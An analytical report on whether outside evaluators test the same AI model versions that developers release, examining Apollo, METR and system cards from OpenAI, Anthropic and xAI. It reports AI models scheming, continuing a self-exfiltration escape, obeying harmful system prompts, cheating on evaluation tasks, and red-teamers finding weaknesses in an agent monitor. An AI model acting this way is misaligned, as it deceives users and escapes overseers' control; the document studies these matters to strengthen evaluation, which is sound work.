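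Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in early snapshots, which followed harmful system prompts far too readily. One snapshot, told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to the training, because it did not think the omission was the only cause. In one set of tests, the system prompt instructed the model to deceive an app's users, for instance by selling them sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models had. Anthropic might have made these changes without Apollo's advice, since it had found the problem itself.

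Anthropic had less success with one fault. When a test led Opus 4 to believe it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, the model generally continued the escape. Anthropic added training against this only late in development, and the released model still largely behaved the same way.

Anthropic released Opus 4 without running Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, and believed that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models. On 24 May, Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's warning about the early snapshot, before any outsider had published results from the same tests on the released model.

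Apollo later ran its tests on the released version and, with Anthropic's permission, published a comparison covering seven tasks. In the "strong nudge" setting, Apollo gave the model a goal in the prompt and insisted that nothing else mattered. Without the nudge, Apollo gave it only the goal, or in one task no goal.

| Setting | Tasks with less scheming after release | Tasks with more | Overall rate |
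|---|---|---|---|
| Strong nudge | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
| No nudge | 5 | 1 | About half the earlier rate |

The later training clearly helped, but less than Anthropic believed. Although the rate without a nudge had halved, it was still higher than that of any Claude Sonnet model Apollo had tested. Anthropic's comparison with "other deployed models" may be fairer if it includes other companies' models, since Apollo notes that it gave its advice before testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

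Anthropic had attributed Apollo's findings largely to the snapshot's obedience to harmful system prompts. If that were the main cause, the biggest improvement should have come under a strong nudge, where the prompt pushes the model hardest, but Apollo found no significant improvement there. Possibly, training against harmful instructions left the model just as likely to pursue Apollo's goals because many of them, such as promoting renewable energy, were harmless in themselves. Outside testing is meant to catch problems like this one, which Anthropic's audits had missed.

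Apollo also later doubted its own advice. It had not known how Anthropic had trained the snapshot, which safeguards the company planned, or which safety level it would apply. Apollo's tests mix a model's ability to scheme with its inclination to scheme, and their results are hard to translate into a recommendation about real use. Apollo now describes the advice as a soft recommendation not to deploy that checkpoint before further investigation and safety training, and says it should have worded it that way. On this reading, Anthropic largely followed the advice by carrying out further safety training, but it did not check whether the training had worked.

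### The versions that METR and the government institutes tested

Published accounts do not always identify the tested version. After METR evaluated GPT-5, a reader asked which model it had tested, since several carry that name. Sato, of METR, replied that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have said so. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 says that the American and British government institutes jointly tested "the new Claude Opus 4 model" before deployment, examining biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and the model's autonomy. It does not name the snapshot they tested.

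Anthropic also promised the institutes a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report, which included scores for every snapshot it had tested. A tester with those scores can see whether the version it tested was unusually weak in some domain. This could matter because Anthropic had found that some snapshots did better in biology and others in cybersecurity.

The UK institute, AISI, has since been more specific about which model versions it tests. When it tested four models for willingness to sabotage safety research, it identified one as a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. It also ran its cyber tests on two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview.

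METR had only a limited period in March 2026 to test an early version of Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR estimated that this version had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If this was the early checkpoint that Epoch AI described, METR's figure probably understates the ability of the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received. Repeating the test on the stronger version might not have helped much, because the early one had already reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

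xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 so that they could test its refusals and look for deception and scheming. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does not name them or report what they found.

OpenAI has given METR progressively better access. For GPT-5, the company answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about matters METR could not observe itself. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer (*GPT-5 is no slowdown*) that greater access had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones. However, METR left some details and exact wording of the checklist out of its public report, so outsiders know less than METR does about how far the assurances went.

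In June 2026, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also had a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to key questions from an earlier risk assessment. METR does not list a promise to report later changes to the model among the things it received, so the assurance is about the model as it stood in June.

METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol but still could not get a usable measurement. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered none of its figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. Repeating an evaluation on the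 released version can remove doubts about which model was tested, but it cannot remove doubts about the test itself, such as how to count cheating.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR understood that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

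### Repeating the tests or describing the changes

The simplest remedy is for the same outsiders to repeat their tests on the release candidate. Apollo had already written its scenarios, so a second round before launch would presumably have taken much less time than the first. It would have been particularly useful because Anthropic had been training the model to correct the behaviour in question. Such training can correct the behaviour in situations the developer thought of and miss others, so scenarios the developer did not design are a good check. The developer would have to leave a few days for this and decide beforehand what result would delay the release, or the second round would come too late to change anything.

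A written statement of what changed after the outside testers' snapshot takes less work than repeating every test. Testers can use it to see which results have become doubtful and ask to repeat those tests. But a list of training changes doesn't measure their effects. For Opus 4, an honest statement would have mentioned the restored dataset and the other changes, and most readers would have concluded that the problem was fixed. Nobody could have learned from it that scheming would halve in one setting and stay the same in another.

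Anthropic gave METR two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR (2026) reviewed both and published an appendix on how its two reviews differed. It promised another review if the final public version contained changes that materially affected its opinion. An outside tester could make the same promise about a model if the developer agreed to tell it about every change to the weights.

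Anthropic has also tried to specify in advance which later models an assessment covers. In its pilot sabotage report of summer 2025, it argued that the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low, and that this conclusion extended to future models within a stated scope. METR, an outside evaluator, examined the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Stating the scope is better than leaving it unstated, because critics can identify later models that fall outside it. However, the developer still decides whether a new model falls within the scope, unless the reviewer can check.

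Testing after release requires the least cooperation from developers, and guarantees that testers have a version that people use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, three of which involved no company. All three concern DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose developers publish the weights, so testers can keep an exact copy. Testers of a closed model such as Opus 4 have to use the developer's service, which may block their questions or hide the model's reasoning, and the developer can update the model in the meantime. Any danger that testers find after release will already have reached users. Testing at this stage is therefore a good way to check the results from an early snapshot, but it is a poor substitute for testing before release.

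### The embedded evaluators

All of these remedies are based on the assumption that the released version matters most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) disputes this, arguing that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst harm could happen inside the company, such as if a misaligned model tampered with the training of its successor. For such risks, the right version to test is an early checkpoint, so testers who arrive shortly before release are too late.

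On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same for his company. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the arrangement might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

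Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

Accenture is the least convincing choice. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A firm of Accenture's size may not depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant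 business with the developers they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
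- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can run checkpoints from that training and read monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, another evaluation group, is the fourth.

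Apollo's right to publish is stronger than METR's was in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its report. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

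Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because each assessor gets only what its assessment needs. METR will be able to compare several checkpoints from one training run, which outside testers have seldom been able to do, and this could show how quickly a result goes out of date. But OpenAI has directed the first assessments at training and internal use, and the agreements do not commit anyone to test the version that users receive or to test it again after an update.

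Embedded evaluators also depend on employees being willing to tell them what changed in a checkpoint. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed one former employee's account that colleagues were now afraid to speak up, and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

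Closer access has already produced some results. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the roughly two to three months between the report and the reviews. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI is due to last four months, so its final results are unlikely before March 2027.

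## What system cards say about the version tested

An evaluator embedded at a developer can ask which checkpoint produced a result. Most other people have only the system card, and OpenAI's December 2024 card for o1 misled even readers who knew the field well.

### The o1 system card

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, before the full model. Many of the scores in the full model's system card were no higher than those of o1-preview, and some were lower. The analyst Dylan Patel took this as a decline and suspected that OpenAI had compressed the weights too far or cut the time the model spent thinking.

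An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that the company had not run some of these benchmarks on the release version. Roon wrote that the released o1 should be better than the checkpoint OpenAI had tested on its benchmark of machine-learning competitions. In another thread, Roon added that the preparedness evaluations, the company's tests for severe risks, had also used an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well. A user asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card. Roon answered that progress was so rapid that the company had more cards to write, and that these tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous rather than to show off their abilities.

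Mowshowitz collected this exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He had drafted a full review of the card before he realised that many of the results were not for the released model. In the draft, he had blamed the weak cybersecurity scores on serious flaws in OpenAI's methods and refused to believe that o1 was no better than o1-preview at working autonomously. Patel had blamed the model for similar numbers, and neither had suspected at first that the numbers came from a different checkpoint.

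Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had published results for a substantially weaker model under o1's name and, by his account, had not mentioned this in the card. The tests were supposed to find dangerous abilities before release, and he did not see how testing a weaker version could do that. He also could not tell whether anyone had tested o1 pro, which gives the model more computation, or how long before release OpenAI had stopped changing the model. On 11 December he sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to o1 and o1 pro. When he published two days later, he had received no substantive answer.

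Some of Mowshowitz's conclusions go further than the evidence. Roon's statements covered the machine-learning benchmark and the preparedness evaluations, but Mowshowitz assumed that the tests of refusals and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) had used the old checkpoint too. One jailbreak result was much worse than o1-preview's, but a finished model can also get worse at resisting jailbreaks. He assumed that METR's tests had not used the old checkpoint, largely because o1 had done well in them. This reasoning is circular, because a reader who infers the version from the score cannot then use the score to learn about the version.

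### Whether the explanation holds

The released o1 was probably more capable than the tested checkpoint, as Roon said, and this makes the mismatch more serious. A company that advertises a model with a weaker checkpoint's scores only undersells it, but a company that uses those scores to certify that the model is not dangerous may clear a model that would have failed. OpenAI had acknowledged in the card that its preparedness results were only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and testing a weaker checkpoint lowers that bound further. As Mowshowitz pointed out, a developer needs an upper bound to decide that a model is safe.

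The explanation could still have been adequate if o1 was far enough below the danger level. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to deploy any model that it rated Medium or lower with its safeguards in place, according to the system card for a later model, o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025). It had rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. The tests therefore only had to show that o1 was below High. Mowshowitz would not have been surprised if the released model deserved Medium in more categories, but he would have been surprised if it deserved High. He worried more that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to rate a future High model as Medium.

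The release was therefore probably justified. But Roon said only which way the two versions differed, not by how much, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the safety margin the difference had used up.

Poor instruction-following can also hide a lot of ability. When METR tested o1, it estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including cases where the model did not use its tools correctly. If a checkpoint completes 30 of 100 tasks, and 49 of its 70 failures are unrelated to its underlying skill, a later version that followed instructions perfectly might complete as many as 79. In the earlier cyber example, that would take the model from far below the threshold of 60 to well above it, even though it had learned nothing new about hacking.

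The pace of progress is a poor excuse for leaving out the information. It might explain why OpenAI did not repeat weeks of expert work, but automated tests take hours or days, and naming the checkpoint takes a minute. OpenAI did both for the o3-mini card less than two months later.

### A list of checkpoints

The o3-mini system card, dated 31 January 2025, says that OpenAI tested two versions, a near-final checkpoint and the launched model, which share a base model and differ by "small incremental post training improvements". The red-teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants used the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI judged that its conclusions from this work remained valid for the released version, and it ran all its other evaluations on the final model.

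OpenAI repeated the quick tests and relied on old results for the slow ones, which is sensible if the change really was small. The exercises it did not repeat included a public contest, run with the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to break the model's safeguards. OpenAI made the near-final checkpoint available for the contest on 4 January, 27 days before the release.

The card also identifies the version next to some of the results. OpenAI notes that the red-teamers who compared o3-mini with o1 and GPT-4o used "an earlier variant". A table on protecting secret passwords labels its column with the release date. These notes help readers who look up a single result without reading the section on scope.

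OpenAI's claim that the conclusions carried over is harder to check, because the section on scope gives no scores for the near-final checkpoint. But a rough check is possible because GPT-4o appears in tests of both versions.

| Version of o3-mini | Test | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-final | Successful attacks in the public contest | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Launched | Jailbreaks from human testers that the model resisted | 97% | 97% |
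| Launched | Difficult harmful requests handled safely | 90% | 80% |

In the red-teaming, the near-final checkpoint beat GPT-4o on safety in an estimated 73% to 83% of comparisons, depending on who rated the answers. Both versions of o3-mini were therefore about as good as GPT-4o at resisting human attackers, and apparently better at handling harmful requests. This fits OpenAI's claim, but the two versions were given different tests, which could have missed a moderate decline between them. OpenAI had evaluated the model throughout its development and may well have had scores that allow a direct comparison.

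### Blanket statements and defaults

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers the whole question in one sentence, which attributes every evaluation to "a near-final release checkpoint". This is better than o1's card, by Mowshowitz's account of it, because it at least warns readers that users received something slightly different. But xAI does not describe what it changed afterwards, explain why the results should still hold, or report repeating any of them. The sentence would be equally true if the company had spent an afternoon adjusting the model's tone or a month training it to hack.

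The Grok 4 Fast card is also unclear about the deployed system prompt. xAI writes that it reduces deception by instructing the model to be honest in the system prompt, but later on the same page it writes that the deployed prompt contains no explicit instruction to avoid deception. On a test of lying under pressure, the model was dishonest 47% of the time without such an instruction and 21% with one. The later statement is more specific, so 47% is probably closer to what users got. Knowing the exact checkpoint would not settle which rate applies, because the same weights produced both.

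By April 2026, xAI had adopted a better rule, under which results in the Grok 4.20 card come from the final deployed checkpoint "unless otherwise stated". xAI mentions only one other version, an early snapshot that outside testers used, and reports no scores from their tests. Readers can therefore assume that nearly every number in the card comes from the final checkpoint.

xAI's system card does not specify whether the dangerous capability tests used the deployed weights. It reports these scores "before safeguards are implemented", and one of the safeguards it lists is training the model to refuse. xAI may have tested the model before that training, in which case the weights differed from the deployed ones. Or it may have tested the deployed weights with the input filters off and an instruction to cooperate, in which case the scores may underestimate the model's capabilities.

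Grok 4.20 can also run as a single agent or as several agents working together. xAI tested the single agent unless it noted otherwise, and it measured dangerous capability only in that mode. Where it tested both, the differences were mostly small, although the multi-agent version's confidence was less accurate (an error of 0.26, against 0.19). Because the hacking and biology tests covered only the single agent, they do not show whether several cooperating agents would do better. As with OpenAI's Pro settings, knowing which checkpoint was tested does not resolve this.

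Anthropic uses a default similar to the Opus 5 card's in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. Anthropic promises to identify which one it used in each test, and says it tests Mythos 5 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5 to measure what ordinary users experience.

The same card distinguishes new findings from inherited ones. Anthropic (2026) explains that its conclusion about automated AI research does not depend on "a bound inherited from a more capable prior model", as its conclusions for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had. Because Mythos 5 was more capable than its predecessors, the company assessed this threshold again. This is useful to state because a card can truthfully report that every test ran on the final snapshot even if its main conclusion depends on tests of another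 model.

Any default relies on the developer to mark every exception. If the developer forgets one, an old result looks exactly like a new one. A list such as the one for o3-mini is safer because OpenAI had to decide where each result belonged.

### Results from several versions at once

Developers sometimes combine results from different checkpoints. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes red-teaming of the models' ability to interpret images. Testers received several near-final checkpoints of each model during the work, and OpenAI grouped the results. If the checkpoints improved during testing, the combined score is an average that may not match any single version. It could understate the released model's safety if OpenAI fixed the faults that testers found, or overstate it if a late round of training caused new ones.

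The card is more precise about which versions were tested for capability. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran a final set on the "launch candidates". Several of the card's biology results distinguish these candidates from the helpful-only variants. The card also specifies that METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of both models. METR's estimate that o3 could succeed half the time on tasks of about an hour and a half therefore applies to an earlier checkpoint, even though OpenAI had also given outside assessors the launch candidates.

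Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a case in which Anthropic looked for signs that the model had deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capability. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one. Including the early snapshots makes sense, because deliberate underperformance at any stage could have distorted Anthropic's decisions. But the sample gives less evidence about the released version than 1,000 transcripts from that version alone would. If none of 1,000 transcripts shows a behaviour, its true rate is probably below 0.3%. If only 250 of them came from the final snapshot, the limit for that version rises to 1.2%. Readers could calculate the actual limit if Anthropic published the number of transcripts from each snapshot.

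### Older models in the comparison columns

The older models in a card's comparison columns may also have changed since launch, as OpenAI warns in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

After publishing the o1 card, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give system messages priority over messages from developers and users. The o3-mini card reports results for this updated GPT-4o, so the GPT-4o columns in the two cards come from different weights, although the model has the same name in both.

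OpenAI in effect publishes some re-tests of its updated models, as columns in their successors' system cards. These columns can show whether a product people have used for months still resists jailbreaks as well as it did at launch. But they cover only the tests OpenAI chose for the new model. The tests may also have changed, so OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable. A date or version name above each column would make the figures much more useful.

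Anthropic generally takes other developers' scores from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards, so a comparison may set a competitor's launch version beside Anthropic's latest model. This matters little for a ranking of programming skill. But if a developer argued that its model adds no risk because a competitor's is already as capable, it would need scores for the version the competitor currently offers.

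### Corrections after publication

Anthropic and OpenAI now put change logs at the front of some of their system cards. These logs record changes to the document and occasionally show that the product changed.

The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first appeared on 9 June 2026. It described new safeguards that would make Fable 5 less effective at helping users develop advanced language models, such as by building the systems that train them. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up competitors that lacked adequate protections. It wrote that these safeguards, unlike those for biology and cybersecurity, "will not be visible to the user". Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage on 10 June in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*.

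On 11 June, Anthropic changed the safeguards and the system card. A classifier now detects such requests and passes them to an Opus model. In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice that another model answered. Programs that use the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless their developers chose automatic fallback.

The change also matters for testing. Under the first design, an outsider measuring Fable 5's skill at AI development could have recorded a low score without knowing that the safeguards had caused it. Under the second, the tester can see that Fable 5 did not answer.

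Anthropic lists the resulting edits in its change log, so a reader can reconstruct much of what happened. It rewrote the description of the safeguards and removed a footnote it considered no longer relevant, about the alignment of models with the earlier design. It kept the discussion of how the earlier design might affect the model's welfare and marked where that discussion refers to the old version.

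The log lists no tests repeated with the new safeguards. Few probably needed repeating, since the weights had not changed and Anthropic had measured underlying ability on Mythos 5. But some of the behavioural tests were run on Fable 5 with its safeguards switched on, and the log does not show which safeguard design was in place.

Several smaller corrections also concern what Anthropic had tested:

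- On 11 June, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the same card. Readers had until then been looking at results under the name of the wrong configuration.
- On 25 June, it corrected its account of a computer-aided design test. The card had described a change in grading that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the test.
- In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" six days after publication. A score that a model reaches with unlimited computation is weaker evidence of what it can do cheaply, and stronger evidence that the test came close to its full ability.

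None of these changes affected a finding about catastrophic risk, but each altered a fact needed to repeat the test. Anyone working from a saved copy of the first edition would have used the wrong settings or model name.

A correction can also change how a system card describes a commitment. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic first described its commitment to publish sabotage reports as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. On 10 February 2026, it changed this to "all future frontier models", to match the wording of the original commitment. The added word could exempt a small, cheap model that was more capable than Opus 4.5 but much less capable than Anthropic's best. The log shows the old wording beside the new.

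On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had configured the earlier evaluation wrongly. The entry in OpenAI's log for Astra does not give the old scores or the size of the error. By contrast, Anthropic gave both the old and new scores when it corrected an Opus 4.6 result by a tenth of a percentage point. Readers need the old figure most when the error is large, since they may have relied on it.

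Other entries in the Astra log help readers judge how much the results prove. On 9 September, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how one test that tempts the model to misbehave relates to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. A good score means less if the model has trained on similar situations, so this information belonged in the first edition. Later that month, OpenAI updated some of the alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix, with a note in the main text. Keeping the two sets of results separate lets readers see when a score changed because the test changed.

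Additions to a system card can introduce errors. In April 2026, a year after releasing o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI added a section to their card on monitoring the models' reasoning. One sentence in the section, which appears to come from another card, introduces an assessment of "GPT-5.2 Thinking", but the discussion that follows is about o3. The card's web version also gives its publication date as 1 March 2024, more than a year too early. In the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI describes how it trained "Grok 4 Code". A copied sentence may be true of both models, but a reader cannot tell whether the developer checked.

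A change log also depends on the developer to record every edit, so independent copies are useful. A copy of the Fable 5 card on another website preserves the text from between the two June revisions. In that version, Anthropic calls the risk from misalignment "low" in the summary but "very low" in the detailed section. This confirms the company's explanation that it later changed the summary to match the rest of the card and had not lowered its estimate after publication.

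A developer can update a model, or even retrain it, without editing its system card, and the card's change log will then not show the update. An empty change log is therefore weak evidence that users still have the version the developer tested.

### Checking a carry-over claim

The cards differ most in how they explain the use of results from another version.

| Card | Version tested | Description of the change | Reason for carrying results over | Results repeated |
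|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | An earlier checkpoint for the preparedness tests, according to Roon | The released model follows instructions better, according to Roon | The tests certify safety and do not display ability, according to Roon | Mowshowitz could not tell |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Near-final for red-teaming and two persuasion studies, launched version for the rest | Small improvements in post-training, same base model | OpenAI judged its conclusions still valid | All other evaluations |
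| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Intermediate checkpoints and launch candidates | None beside the account of the capability tests | None beside that account | Automated capability tests |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | Near-final for everything | None | None | None reported |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Final by default, early snapshot for outside testers | None for the early snapshot | None, but xAI reports no scores from the outside tests | xAI's own evaluations, by default |
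| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Final snapshots by default | New design for one group of safeguards, two days after publication | None in the change log | None in the change log |

To check such a claim, a reader needs to know which version produced each result and what the developer changed afterwards. The o3-mini card identifies the version but describes the later changes only briefly, as "small incremental" improvements. These could include training on programming or on refusals, which would raise doubts about different results. Stating the purpose of the training, its approximate length and the date when the weights became final would help readers decide which results to question.

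The reader also needs scores for both versions on the same test, and the threshold. Anthropic's addendum for Opus 4.1 comes closest to providing these. It gives paired scores for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and a level of concern for some of the tests, and it lists the tests that Anthropic left out. The addendum compares two releases, but developers could present two checkpoints of one model in the same way. They would seldom need extra tests, because they usually evaluate several checkpoints during training.

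In the cyber example, suppose the experts tested a checkpoint that scored 40% on an automated test of 500 questions, and the released version scored 42%. Suppose the developer also reports that only the released version answered 35 of the questions correctly, and only the checkpoint answered another 25 correctly. A reader can then calculate, at the usual 5% risk of error, that the score rose by no more than about 4.5 points, well within the allowance of 8. The reader would still have to judge whether the automated test measures what the experts were looking for, but could check the claim that the change was small.

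Readers can check some claims by comparing cards. xAI left its assessments of autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risk unchanged from Grok 4 to Grok 4 Fast, which it found less capable in dangerous domains. The Grok 4 Fast card contains no scores for Grok 4, but xAI published some seven months later in the Grok 4.20 card.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 43% | 30% |
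| Knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | 79% | 81.4% |
| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 87% | 85.2% |
| Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | 83% | 77.5% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55% | 54.5% |

The claim largely holds, with one small exception on multiple-choice questions. The hacking challenges, which are closer to real attacks, show a clear drop. None of these tests directly measures nuclear or radiological knowledge, so the evidence for leaving those assessments unchanged is weaker. Readers could have seen all this at once if the original card had included a second column.

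Competition gives developers a reason to be vague. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that detailed cards help rivals find weaknesses, and that a company draws less criticism for a poor card than for none. But a clearer label would have helped OpenAI with o1. Roon considered the released model better than o1-preview in every meaningful way, but a prominent analyst had concluded from OpenAI's card that it was worse.
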